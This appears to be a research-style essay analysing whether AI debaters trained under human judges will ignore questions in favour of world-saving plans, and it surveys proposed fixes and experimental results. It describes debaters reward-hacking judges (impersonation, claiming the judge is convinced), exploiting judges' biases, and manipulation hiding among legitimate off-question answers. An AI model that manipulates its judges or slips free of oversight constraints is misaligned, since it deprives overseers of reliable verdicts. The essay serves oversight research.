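With d = 100, the threshold rises from 2.1% to 11%. With d = 1,000, so that encouraging a false claim does as much harm as encouraging a true one does good, it rises to 51%. The deduction makes it harder for improbable claims to win, but it doesn't affect Collman's main case, in which debate works, Bob's claim is true and he can convince the judge of it. As p approaches 1, d stops mattering and Bob wins whenever b is greater than 21.

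Alice can argue about these values too. She might say that b is smaller than Bob claims, or that c is much larger. Collman argues that anyone who expects debate to answer questions reliably must be confident that there is usually no compelling argument for a non-answer, and that doubting his own argument is far from enough. That is a fair demand of someone claiming reliability. But for Collman's own claim that debaters usually won't answer, Bob's argument must also remain compelling after Alice's best reply.

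### Asking later

Collman thinks it is natural to object to the judge's apparent hurry. If the debaters know something valuable, people can probably get it out of them later by asking the right question. The judge could follow the rules today and leave important matters for a careful process over the next few days or weeks.

This objection reduces b in the inequality. If people would get the same information anyway, rewarding Bob only gets it to them sooner. Suppose the delay would lose 1% of the original 1,000 points. Then b is 10, which is less than a + c = 21, so Alice wins even if the judge is certain that Bob is right. Bob can win only if the delay would lose more than 2.1% of the value.

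Collman replied that delay loses far more than people assume. By his very rough estimate, the expansion of the universe carries about two stars per second permanently out of reach. He put the expected loss at 10^20 possible lives per second if there is a significant probability that humanity is alone in the universe. He thought existential risk made the loss much greater, because each second the world fails to spend on reducing it might lose a thousand stars on a wildly optimistic view, and his own guess was closer to ten million. He asked readers whether the first estimate was wrong. He recommended speed only where other things are equal, not careless haste, and he thought a highly capable debater might persuade a judge of this because it is true.

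A judge who counts the stars lost to delay must also measure c in stars. If ignoring questions makes an AI system harder to control, and this raises the risk of extinction even slightly, the loss could outweigh everything gained by hearing the information a week early. Collman anticipated the reply that following the protocol is the best way to reduce existential risk because it leads to a safer and more flexible system. He answered that Bob could replace his bold plan with a way to make the debate protocol safer, or with a more cautious approach to existential risk. A judge who cares about safety would then find it hard to explain why a direct answer to today's question is worth more.

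This answer is stronger than the astronomy example because it gives a cautious judge a reason to rule for Bob. It still doesn't show that waiting does harm when people ask good questions. A team that regularly asked "How could we make this protocol safer?" would get Bob's suggestion as a direct answer. The objection that such suggestions can wait is strongest when people know what to ask, and it weakens as the debaters become better than people at choosing questions.

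### The cost to training

Developers steer a question-answering system by choosing its questions. If they want it to improve at medicine, they ask about medicine. Collman points out that once the debaters ignore the question, changing it no longer changes the training data. The developers would have to change the world so that something else became the most valuable thing to say, which is much harder than writing a new question. The output would still vary, because each debate adds information that the next debaters can take into account. But a debater might keep telling people to do the same urgent thing until they did it.

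This gives the judge a reason to rule for Alice. If rewarding Bob would seriously damage training, a judge who cares about consequences should count that damage, which makes c large. If the damage is slight, there is less to worry about. Collman found this argument plausible but not decisive, and expected it to succeed only when the off-question answer isn't too much more valuable than the direct one. With b = 1,000 and a = 1, Alice is safe at every credence only if c is at least 999.

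He also thought the objection supported a mixed policy better than strict obedience to the rules. The judge could reward the better direct answer with some probability, which might depend on the context, and the most valuable off-question answer the rest of the time. If the probability of rewarding the direct answer is 90% in every debate, a debater who wants to win should answer directly every time. Debaters will give both kinds of answer only if they can recognise contexts in which an off-question answer is more likely to win.

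An unimportant question is one such context. Bob can argue that training needs to encourage direct answers only to important questions, and that 2 + 2 isn't one. If the judge agrees, c falls to zero for this debate, and the threshold drops from 2.1% to 0.1%. The argument is persuasive in any single trivial case, but a judge who accepts it gives debaters an incentive to present more and more questions as trivial.

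Collman also doubted that rewarding Bob would stop training progress. The debaters might still improve at finding and defending valuable information, even though the developers no longer chose the subjects. A debater might then persuade the judge that a steady supply of the most useful information is better for the world than a system that answers questions. The judge could be right about that even if the debaters were no longer answering questions.

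### Does this happen at practical levels of capability?

Developers could accept all of this for perfect debaters and still expect weaker ones to do the work they need. Collman thought this unlikely and wanted a strong argument before relying on it. He suggested that the problem might start once a system outperforms its users at answering "What question is most useful to ask next?", because it will then often be able to find information more useful than a direct answer. The information must also be useful enough to outweigh the downside that the judge sees in breaking the rules. Collman expected a general question-answerer to reach this point quite soon after it became useful, though he called the prediction vague and highly dependent on the judge. A narrow system might go a long time without the problem.

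Accounts from 2026 of AI systems doing research give some indirect evidence about this condition. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes what the company calls an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI classified its coding agents' output by kind of work, with deciding what to work on as the first category, and found that high-level planning remained a "minimal fraction" of the output. Over the previous six months, people had also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

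Anthropic, another AI developer, gives a similar picture in *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, which describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. According to The State of AI, a secondary source, the report says the company's model, Claude, still falls substantially short at choosing goals. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that, of three possible futures Anthropic set out, the company sees itself on the path where AI research keeps getting more efficient while humans keep control of its direction.

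These accounts suggest that expert researchers at the two companies were still choosing most of the important questions in mid-2026, but they don't show that AI systems would choose worse ones. OpenAI measured what its researchers delegated, and the researchers may have kept planning for themselves for reasons other than the agents' ability. It also counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. Writing a good research question takes far fewer tokens than writing the code to investigate it, so planning could be a small share of the output even if the agents did it well. A direct test would have people and AI systems independently propose the next question, then compare how useful the answers are.

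Collman's condition also compares a system with its own users, who are seldom expert researchers. Someone who asks how much of a painkiller to take may not know that it is more useful to ask whether the drug is safe with their other medicine. A system could know this years before it could set priorities for a research laboratory. The condition may therefore hold for some users and subjects long before it holds in general, although in a case like this the useful information is still closely related to what the user asked.

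What counts as practical also depends on how debate will be used. Collman, in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, later wrote that he expected the main disagreement to be about whether debate could help to safely automate alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), rather than whether it would work for arbitrarily powerful systems. He wasn't sure that debate would be useless for this, but he doubted that systems too weak to cause a catastrophe would speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold. Rohin Shah replied that he usually thought about scaling debate "till human obsolescence" rather than all the way to superintelligence.

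Shah's target is more modest than perfect play, but a system that makes human researchers obsolete must choose research questions at least as well as they do. It would meet Collman's condition before reaching the end of the range Shah had in mind. Developers who want only an assistant for well-defined tasks could stop much earlier. So the practical objection is reasonable if debate is used to supervise something like OpenAI's research intern, but much weaker if it is used to supervise a system that replaces researchers.

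### From answering to ignoring

Collman expects debaters to shift gradually from answering "4" to offering a plan for saving the world as the system becomes more capable. They would first clarify the question, then adjust it, generalise it, extend it, append other information and finally ignore it, with stronger supporting arguments along the way.

Suppose a village council asks which pump to buy for its well. A debater can clarify the question by explaining that the answer depends on whether the water is for drinking or irrigation, and recommend a pump for each. It can adjust the question by recommending the pump with the lowest cost over ten years, because fuel will cost more than the pump. It can generalize the question by comparing pumps with other ways of supplying water, or extend it by recommending a pump and adding that the council should test the well for arsenic. In the next stage,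 the debater recommends a pump and also reports that the refrigerator holding the clinic's vaccines has failed. In the last stage, it discusses only the refrigerator, the vaccines and how to replace them before an outbreak.

The council would probably welcome the early changes, since a good engineer would make them too. By the time a debater adds the news about the refrigerator, judges have already rewarded it for deciding what the council needs to know. Leaving out the pump then makes room for more about the vaccines. Early in training, a judge might have refused to reward an answer about refrigerators, but each new answer differs only a little from one that has already won.

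Collman gave a simple version of this path to check that no sudden jump was necessary. A debater with k bits uses k − x for the direct answer and x for other valuable information, and x rises from 0 to k one bit at a time. A commenter objected that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, makes small changes to the numbers inside the model, not to the bits of its answer. Collman agreed and said he didn't expect training to follow this particular path. He meant only that many smooth paths lead from a direct answer to other useful information.

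Training will follow a smooth path only if each step also improves the debater's chance of winning, so the added information must be worth more to the judge than the part of the answer it replaces. In the pump example, training could stop at the answer that mentions both the pump and the refrigerator if naming a pump takes one line and the judge still wants to know which one to buy.

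## Is it a fault if the judge rewards the more important answer?

If the refrigerator holding the clinic's vaccines has failed, the village council is better off knowing, even though it asked which pump to buy. A judge who rewards the news for that reason isn't mistaken about the world. Collman accepts this, and he doesn't claim that debate becomes unaligned in the limit, meaning that debaters trained indefinitely would work against what people want. If their output always told people how best to improve the world, he would call that a good problem to have.

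The original proposal gives this view some support. Irving and colleagues introduce debate as a way for AI systems to learn "complex human goals and preferences", so that they become useful for difficult real-world tasks. On that reading, answering questions is a means to an end, and a council teaches the debaters more about what it cares about by rewarding the news about the vaccines than by insisting on hearing about pumps.

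Collman was concerned with training, when debaters are still learning and judges still make mistakes. He thought it was probably undesirable for a debate format to favour off-question answers in general, though he wasn't sure. A commenter asked how that could be true if the judge was rational.

### The commenter's dilemma

Suppose that rewarding off-question answers does harm, and that people can work this out in advance. The commenter argued that a rational judge can work it out too and will refuse to reward such answers. If the judge rewards them anyway, a debater must have deceived or manipulated the judge. The commenter agreed that this would probably happen under optimal play, but it is a separate problem, because a debater who can manipulate the judge could win with anything, including a false direct answer. So either rewarding off-question answers is harmless or the judge was manipulated,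 and Collman hadn't shown that a rational judge would do harm by choosing the more important answer.

Collman conceded that he had written about consequentialist judges, not rational ones, and that the problem arises only where manipulation is possible. But he expects all humans, and all groups of humans, to have inconsistencies that optimal debaters would exploit. Judges will therefore reward some off-question answers for good reasons and others because a debater has manipulated the judge. His main reply was that the correct verdicts make the incorrect ones harder to detect, because when an off-question answer wins, an observer can't easily tell which kind of verdict it was.

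### Losing a warning sign

Correct verdicts for important but off-question answers could make manipulation much harder to detect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer believes that 2% of her systems have learned to manipulate judges, and that such a system gives off-question answers half the time. If judges never reward these answers, a sound system might still give one 1% of the time, perhaps by misreading a question. A single off-question answer then raises the probability of manipulation from 2% to just over 50%, which is high enough to justify an investigation. If judges instead reward off-question answers that report something important, and sound systems have learned to give them 40% of the time, the same observation raises the probability only to about 2.5%.

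The developer has lost only one warning sign, and it would have missed a system that manipulated the judge while giving a direct answer. She can still examine the judge's reasons, though that takes much longer than checking whether anyone mentioned a pump.

When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice to solve mathematics problems without a critic, she sometimes declared a problem flawed, and the judge tended to reward this even though her final answer was wrong. She still did it occasionally when they trained her with a critic. When a problem really is flawed, saying so can be the most helpful response, so the behaviour alone doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. Kenton and colleagues could recognise it as a trick because they had a reference answer to every problem. Without reference answers, an overseer would have to find out whether the problem really was flawed.

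Judges may not notice the manipulation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias, such as professional-sounding jargon or unnecessary length. These techniques moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of judges identified the side that had used a technique when asked afterwards. Judges who identified it had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, so noticing may have helped them resist.

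The researchers told the debaters to use these techniques, and kept only debates in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI models. They didn't test whether training would produce the same behaviour. Still, the study suggests that a judge's sense of having decided fairly gives an overseer only weak evidence for telling good exceptions from bad ones.

### Why the judge can't simply promise

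A judge who understands this might resolve never to reward a non-answer. Collman replied that humans can't make binding commitments in advance, even if they say they are committed. A judge who promises to reward only direct answers still has to decide, after hearing Bob, whether to keep the promise. The judge can believe that exceptions are bad in general but think, perhaps wrongly, that this one is different.

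Suppose ten exceptions each appear to gain 50 points. Nine do, but the tenth is a manipulation that loses 1,000. Allowing all ten gives 9 × 50 − 1,000 = −550, so a strict rule would have been better. A rational judge who remembered that record would refuse every time, as the commenter said. But a debater can argue that the current case is one of the nine, and the debater behind the tenth has just as much reason to argue this. So the judge must know that exceptions are harmful on average and also distrust convincing arguments for making one now, even sound ones.

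Developers could have someone else review the exceptions. Collman thought this might only change the debaters' task, because the winning exceptions would then be those that persuade both the judge and the reviewer. But persuading both is harder, and extra people can help. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's judgements by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. About a third of the group verdicts were still wrong, even though each question had only two possible answers.

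### Steering by the choice of questions

Cover makes harmful verdicts harder to find. Off-question answers also take away a means of preventing them.

Collman pointed out that when developers can no longer steer training by choosing the questions, they lose a safety measure as well as control over the training data. Developers might know of a narrow class of questions on which honest answers reliably win, or on which a dishonest answer couldn't do much damage. They could train on those questions first and add riskier ones as they gained confidence in the judge. This works only if the question limits what the debaters talk about. If a developer asks how many primes there are up to 20 and a debater responds with a plan for rebuilding the electricity grid, the judge has to assess the kind of claim the developer was keeping for later.

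The developer also loses a way to check the judge. Kenton and colleagues detected reward hacking by comparing the judge's verdicts with the reference answers. In the runs without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. If she had responded to the problems with advice about something else, the reference answers would have shown that she hadn't solved them, but not whether the judge was right to reward the advice. A developer who accepts off-question answers would need another way to check their value, such as following the advice and waiting for the results.

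Developers could still influence the subject indirectly, by choosing judges with particular concerns or telling the debaters about particular problems, but this would give them much less control than asking a question does. A judge who cares about public health could reward a claim about vaccines, sewage or road safety, and the developer wouldn't know in advance which of these the judge would have to assess.

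### More room for false claims

A question also limits the lies a debater can tell. If someone asks which of three pumps is cheapest to run, only two recommendations can be false, and an opponent knows where to look for the error. Without a question, a dishonest debater can search all subjects for a claim that suits the judge's biases.

Suppose each false claim has an independent 1% chance of exploiting a weakness in the judge that the opponent can't correct in the space available. The probability that at least one claim will work is about 18% with 20 false claims (1 − 0.99^20) and about 99% with 500. Real weaknesses aren't independent, since jargon that easily impresses a judge on one subject will do so on many others, so the true probability would rise more slowly. But a debater needs only one claim that works, and training rewards finding one.

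Honest debaters gain freedom too, since they can choose from everything they know. That may be enough to protect the judge if some true answer is more valuable than any believable lie. But false plans can promise more than true ones, which are limited to what is possible. Collman suggested that most judges would be biased towards a radical solution that saves the world and against a plea to follow the rules. He wasn't sure how much this bias would matter, because developers choose the judges.

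Another commenter doubted that optimal play would produce anything resembling a real plan. One of the milder outcomes the commenter imagined was a design for a perpetual motion machine, with a detailed physical argument that hid a single division of zero by zero. Collman answered that he was assuming debate otherwise worked. That is a fair defense of his central claim, but it can't show that off-question answers are safe during training, when nobody yet knows whether the assumption holds.

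Two findings by Kenton and colleagues suggest that training may favour claims that work on many questions. Reward hacking developed faster when they used only a fifth of their problems, and skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics did. They explain that a judge's errors may be much the same on every question, whereas each problem calls for its own mathematics. They warn that even a few exploitable questions could therefore have outsized effects. An off-question appeal would be an extreme case, since a debater could reuse a successful one on any question. However, the judge in these experiments was a small AI model, and the experiments did not test off-question appeals such as offering the judge a plan to save the world.

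Errors that many judges share are especially useful to such a debater, because consulting more judges doesn't average them out. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* is about these errors. The institute, a British government body that studies AI safety, notes there that both its own outline of a safety argument for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point.

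### Proof or another claim

A debater who tells only the truth still has to decide how much of it to prove. Collman expects new claims to crowd out proof, and extending the earlier comparison of two claims to a whole transcript shows how far this could go.

A debater has 1,000 characters, divided into blocks of 100. Stating a claim takes one block, and the judge then gives it a 30% probability of being true. One block of argument raises this to 50%, and a second raises it to 60%. The judge again multiplies each claim's value by its probability. The debater can offer seven claims, and the table shows the points each block would add.

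| Claim | Value if true | Stating it | First block of argument | Second block of argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| B | 900 | 270 | 180 | 90 |
| C | 800 | 240 | 160 | 80 |
| D | 700 | 210 | 140 | 70 |
| E | 600 | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| F | 500 | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| G | 400 | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The debater does best by choosing the ten most valuable blocks. It states A, B, C and D with one block of argument each, and uses the remaining two blocks to state E and F without support. This earns 2,030 points. The debater stops defending A after one block because a second would add 100 points, while stating F adds 150.

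Now suppose that A is the direct answer and the judge gives points only for A. The debater would use one block to state A and nine to defend it. If that raised the judge's confidence in A to 95%, the score would be 950, and people would have one answer they could rely on. Under the broader rule, they get six claims, four of which the judge believes at 50% and two at 30%. The debater earns more than twice as many points but leaves the judge much less sure of A.

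Because the game is zero-sum, the opponent has some reason to rebut false claims. If A is false and one block is enough to reduce the judge's confidence from 50% to 10%, the opponent gains 400 points, which is more than any block in the table would add. Large errors that are easy to expose should therefore attract criticism, but small ones may not. Refuting F completely would gain at most 150 points. If that took two blocks, the opponent would gain at most 75 points per block and would do better to state a new claim worth 120.

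A longer word limit would leave more room for proof, but developers who relax the limit may get more persuasion instead of better proofs. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit for Bob, the critic, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but kept him from fully explaining subtle errors.

### When weak support is enough

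Collman thought a transcript full of weakly supported claims could still be useful, because some claims lead people to consider a possibility that they can then test for themselves. He wrote that a system offering many important hypotheses, each easy to test at low risk, would be "a great system" even if it made no strong case for their truth.

Suppose claim F is that the village well contains arsenic. The judge believes it at 30%, and a test would cost the equivalent of 5 points and harm nobody. Testing has an expected value of 0.30 × 500 − 5 = 145 points. It also settles whether the well contains arsenic, so the council learns more from it than it would have from several more blocks of argument. The off-question answer was useful because it prompted the test, and that benefit would justify a few false alarms.

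But suppose F is that releasing a modified microbe into the river would remove the arsenic, and the only way to find out is to release it. If the claim is false, the microbe does 10,000 points of damage. The council should go ahead only if 500p > 10,000(1 − p), which requires a probability above 95%. If the judge believes the claim at 30%, the council can't use it unless someone finds a safer test. The missing argument matters here because the council can't safely run an experiment instead.

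The number of claims matters too. If 30% of the hypotheses are true, people will run more than three tests on average for each success. A village can manage that with water samples, but not with trials that each take five years. Slow tests also do little to help training, because the debaters will have learned from the judge's verdicts long before the results arrive.

Collman saw a further danger in hypotheses that look safe to test but aren't. The debater who proposes one may earn more points by moving on to another claim, and an opponent who could show that the test is dangerous may also have something more valuable to say. In that case, neither debater has a reason to use space checking the risk.

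## Which changes would keep judges to the question?

A consequentialist judge rewards Bob's off-question answer when pb > a + c, where pb is that answer's expected value as a training signal, a is the value of rewarding Alice's direct answer, and c is the harm from weakening the link between questions and answers. A developer who wants direct answers has to change one of these quantities, keep the argument about them away from the judge, or find a judge who doesn't weigh them. Collman considered several ways to do this in *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won’t answer your question* and thought most of them unpromising. Developers could also pay judges for accuracy, which he didn't discuss.

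### Discarding the output

A judge may want Bob to win so that people will receive his plan. Developers can remove this motive by discarding the output of every debate that a human judges and keeping only the verdict, which they use to train an AI judge to predict human verdicts. The AI judge decides all other debates, and people receive only the winning answers from those. Collman calls this the counterfactual oracle trick, where an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions.

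The trick removes the value of Bob's plan in the present debate, which raises the credence he needs in the earlier example from 1.4% back to 2.1%. It doesn't remove the value of encouraging such plans in later debates, so Bob still wins. Collman points out that the judge now rewards him only for the sake of future output.

That value could even grow. If people judge one debate in a hundred, the AI judge applies what it learned from them to the other 99, so each human verdict influences many other rulings. Developers can't avoid this by discarding the verdict as well as the answer, because then the human would teach the debaters nothing. This approach also requires people to spend hours on debates whose answers nobody is allowed to use.

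### Fixing the answers in advance

If the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", Bob can't submit a plan as his answer. Collman thinks this solves the problem in practice, though not in principle. Bob can still describe the plan in his supporting arguments and ask the judge to reward him for it by ruling for the wrong answer. But the trained system's answer will be a single word, so people gain little from encouraging plans unless they also read the arguments. This makes b smaller.

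The restriction works well only for questions with a known list of possible answers. For other questions, people have to narrow down the answer by asking a series of yes/no questions. Twenty of these can distinguish 2^20, or about a million, possibilities, which is enough to find one town on a long list. But English text carries roughly one bit per character by a common estimate, so a 1,000-character bridge inspection plan would take about a thousand perfectly chosen questions. Collman worried about competitiveness, because a safe system can't protect people who choose a faster one instead. He also thought fixed answers could be unsafe when the only safe reply is to point out a misunderstanding in the question.

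Samuel Bowman, who worked on debate at New York University and Anthropic, described a partial solution in his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. As in Kosoy's proposal, the debaters' rewards depend on the judge's stated confidence in each of two answers. If neither debater has made a complete case, the judge can stay at 50–50 even when one argued much better, so she can avoid endorsing either answer to a faulty question. But this doesn't teach the debaters to explain the fault, because neither gains anything at 50–50.

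Developers could add a third option, "the question rests on a mistake", and let debaters argue for it. That would cover the misunderstandings Collman had in mind. Adding "something else matters more" as an option would again let judges reward important answers over correct ones.

### Judges who follow rules

Collman imagines hiring "Kant 2.0", a judge who, like Kant, thinks some duties hold regardless of the consequences. This judge never compares pb with a + c. She asks which response best answers the question and rules for Alice.

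Collman suggested that a debater could argue this judge out of her principles, perhaps by using updateless decision theory, on which an agent should act on the policy it would have chosen in advance. He also doubted that people would want a powerful system to learn from her values. If the question were how to culture a dangerous pathogen, she would reward the clearest correct instructions. A second, consequentialist reviewer could withhold such answers, and Collman thought this two-step process might work. He didn't mention that the reviewer's decisions would have to be kept out of training, because otherwise debaters would again have a consequentialist to persuade.

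Finding these judges would be a research project in itself. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges". Their model was the "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, did so for years, and improved with practice and in teams. Developers might identify good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people given more time, or experts. They would need debates with known answers to check whether this method works.

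Filters in recent experiments mostly test whether participants are careful. Carro and colleagues recruited people through the online research platform Prolific and required an approval rate of 95% on earlier tasks. Liu and colleagues required 100%, then excluded 31 of their 400 participants for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. But a careful reader may still break a rule if convinced that doing so would save the world. To screen for this, developers would have to give candidates a good reason to break the rules and see who refused. Candidates who passed could still be persuaded later, because debaters may find better arguments than the developers did.

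Selecting judges is even harder when many are needed. Irving and Askell couldn't rule out that training would need thousands to tens of thousands of people for up to tens of millions of short interactions. If one candidate in a thousand passed the test, developers would have to screen ten million people to find 10,000 judges.

A panel that decides by majority vote could keep to the question even if some of its judges don't. Suppose each judge keeps to the question with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of five then does so about 84% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, however, the figure falls to about 32%, which is worse than a single judge. Independence is also an optimistic assumption when every judge has read the same argument from Bob.

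Training judges has a different limitation. Bowman's team had students from a university debating team practise for several hours a week over several months, and the judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. More practice might remove some of those errors, but feedback corrects false beliefs, and the judge in Collman's example has none. She knows that 2 + 2 is 4 and still rules for Bob. Collman concluded that choosing better human judges could make a big difference to when the problem appears but would not solve it.

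### An advocate for the rules

Developers could add another AI system whose only job is to argue that the judge should follow the rules. The judge would still weigh consequences, but she would always hear the case for a large c.

Collman expected that training this advocate would require human verdicts, perhaps from a Kantian judge. His larger objection is that the advocate adds nothing under optimal play. If a persuasive case for the rules existed, the best debaters would already know it and would answer the question directly so they could use it, so if they ignore the question, no such case exists.

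With weaker debaters, an advocate might sometimes find an argument the debaters missed. Suppose the advocate persuades the judge to reward the direct answer 30% of the time. Collman calls this a "saving throw", after the dice roll that gives a role-playing character a last chance to escape harm. The debaters' incentives make this chance smaller than it looks. Against an opponent who answers directly, a debater who ignores the question wins 70% of the time, compared with 50% for one who also answers directly. Against an opponent who ignores the question, the figures are 50% and 30%. A debater therefore does better by ignoring the question in both cases. Once both debaters have learned this, the transcript will contain no direct answer for the judge to reward, even if the advocate convinces her that she should. Debaters will learn to answer directly only if the advocate succeeds more than half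 the time.

### Short statements, judged alone

Bob needs space to explain why his plan matters, how the verdict affects training and why this case deserves an exception. Local judging leaves him little, because the judge sees only one contested claim and a short statement from each side. Collman expected this to help because the judge would often see the conclusion that she should break the rules without the argument for it. If her instructions are to do X and one of the conclusions she sees is "Don't do X", she will probably do X. He also thought that a limit of about 1,000 characters per debater made the more exotic ways of hijacking a judge's mind much less likely.

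Experiments with human judges have used statements of this size. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, allowed 750 characters a turn, and Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words. In both cases, however, the judge read the whole debate. Collman warned that the temptation returns at every step unless developers throw out the transcript and arrange for "judge amnesia". Giving each claim to a new judge would have nearly the same effect.

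OpenAI's rules moved partly the other way. Christiano explained to Demski that, under the rules that replaced those of 2019, debaters settled a narrower dispute and then returned to the original one with new arguments, so that a debater who had made an untenable claim in that original dispute would eventually be penalized for it. This helps punish dishonesty, but it also gives the judge more of the surrounding debate to think about.

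Debaters can also dispute the rules. Suppose Alice objects that Bob's plan doesn't answer the question, and Bob replies that it should win anyway. If the recursion rule applies, the next judge has to decide that dispute, and sees the best case for breaking the rules that Bob can fit into the space allowed. Developers could forbid debaters to dispute the rules, but they would depend on the judge to enforce the ban. Collman was wary of claiming that a superintelligence couldn't persuade a hand-picked, well-trained judge in 1,000 characters.

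Local judging can miss misleading overall impressions, and isolating the judge can also let misunderstandings go uncorrected. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on theoretical computer science in which the lay judge had only minimal interaction with the debaters, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater could easily have corrected the mistake but didn't know what the judge was thinking. In the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

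### A judge that isn't human

Collman thought that reliable answers from highly capable debaters would probably require a non-human judge in every debate. A model that predicts human verdicts wouldn't qualify, because it would also predict the human's decision to reward Bob. He wanted a judge that would use debate to further human values within certain constraints, instead of applying those values afresh in each verdict. He didn't know how to build one, but thought he might find an approach he could trust. He put off the related idea of amplifying an assistant rather than a human.

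A simpler candidate is a model trained on correct answers. Bowman's group made one by fine-tuning Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to judge debates over questions about short stories, where the researchers knew the correct answers. The judge learned to predict which answer is right, not which verdict does the most good, so nothing in that training favours a plan for saving the world. It still has to generalise to questions without known answers. On free-form questions, a judge that assesses only correctness also favours safe, trivial answers, such as "it could be improved" for the bridge.

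AI judges also have weaknesses that debaters can learn to exploit. Kenton and colleagues repeated their training with a weaker judge that couldn't solve the problems by itself. Without a critic, Alice learned tricks such as impersonation and remarks like "The judge is convinced". Adding a critic and then a rebuttal from Alice raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and a critic alone, so more argument can make up for some of a judge's weakness. But Alice's tricks had nothing to do with consequences, so a judge who never thinks about the state of the world can still reward something other than a good answer.

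### Paying for accuracy

A developer who keeps human judges can give them a personal incentive to prefer the direct answer, usually through a scoring rule. This is a formula that calculates a score from a judge's stated probability and the eventual outcome. The rule is proper if judges maximise their expected score by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if any other statement gives them a lower expected score.

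Let q be the probability that the judge privately gives to Alice's answer being correct, and r the probability she reports. Let x be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The developer pays, in dollars,

10 × (1 − (x − r)²).

The expected squared error is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to

(r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The judge can't change the second term, which reflects her own uncertainty. The first term is zero when she reports r = q and positive otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. Squaring matters because if the developer paid 10 × (1 − |x − r|) instead, a judge who was 95% sure would earn on average 9.05 by saying so and 9.50 by claiming certainty.

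Suppose the judge is 95% confident that the direct answer is correct. If she reports 0.95, her expected squared error is 0.0475 and she earns 9.53 on average. If she reports 0.05 to reward Bob, her expected squared error is 0.8575 and she earns 1.43 on average. The off-question verdict lowers her average earnings by 10 × (0.95 − 0.05)², or 8.10.

This payment deters only a judge who thinks that less than $8.10 is at stake. If she treats one point in the earlier inequality as worth a dollar, the amount she loses by ruling for Bob rises from 21 to 29.10, and the credence she needs to rule for him rises from 2.1% to 2.9%. To stop a judge who is certain of Bob's claim, the developer would have to make her lose at least $979 in pay for that verdict, about 121 times the current payment, and Bob could still describe a plan worth more than that. Accuracy pay is a reasonable defence against mild temptations,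 such as a useful aside about pumps, but a poor one when the judge believes that lives depend on her verdict.

The penalty may deter misreporting less than the example suggests, because Bob may not need a report as low as 0.05. If the debater given more than half of the probability wins, the judge can make Bob win by reporting 0.49, which costs her only $2.12. If rewards vary with the stated probability, as in Bowman's design, she can help Bob a little by reporting 0.85, which costs her ten cents. A squared penalty punishes large misreports heavily but small ones hardly at all, and the effects of small misreports from many judges add up in training.

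Researchers also measure judges by their average squared error, called the Brier score. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate. They worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge. Under the payment above, average earnings would have risen from 7.28 to 7.69 with debate and fallen from 7.34 to 6.65 with consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% would have earned 7.50.

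### What experimenters paid

Michael and colleagues came closest to scoring judges in this way. Their 19 participants, most of them from the university's debating team, argued and judged questions about stories that the judge hadn't read. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue the debate. The logarithm is also strictly proper. A judge who is 95% sure loses about 3.82 points on average by reversing her report, as much as the penalty for 76 extra rounds. The length penalty encouraged judges to stop once another round would tell them little. It may have worked too well at times, since in a third of the wrong verdicts the judge had stopped too early for the debaters to rebut her final reasoning.

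The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of these scores, showed them the correct answer after each debate and ranked them on a leaderboard. Bowman described the incentives as "cookies and praise". Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answers so that they could correct their mistakes quickly, and noted that this feedback might not be available when AI systems are trained or used.

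Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 each, plus $0.50 for naming the real culprit, and had them first judge a practice debate with immediate feedback. A participant who was 95% sure of the culprit would lose 45 cents on average by deliberately choosing the other suspect. The manipulative techniques still swayed verdicts, so this bonus and a practice round weren't enough to protect sincere judges from persuasive tricks. Everyone was eligible for the same bonus, so the study can't show how much worse the judges would have done without it.

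In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025), participants judged one another's debates and essays. They were paid for each correct answer about who, if anyone, was defending a position they didn't hold, and which argument was most persuasive. The experimenters knew who was pretending, but they had no independent way to check which argument was most persuasive. The debaters' own bonuses depended on what a majority of at least three peers thought. If developers paid judges for agreeing with one another on questions that have no known answer, a judge would earn most by predicting her colleagues' answers, so she would have a financial reason to reward Bob whenever she expected them to.

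### The pull towards checkable questions

The developer can compute x only if someone knows, or will find out, whether the direct answer is correct. A village council can measure which of two pumps uses less fuel, but it can't look up the answer to the more important question of whether the village should spend its money on water or on the clinic. If the developer rewards accuracy, it can score only the answer about the pumps.

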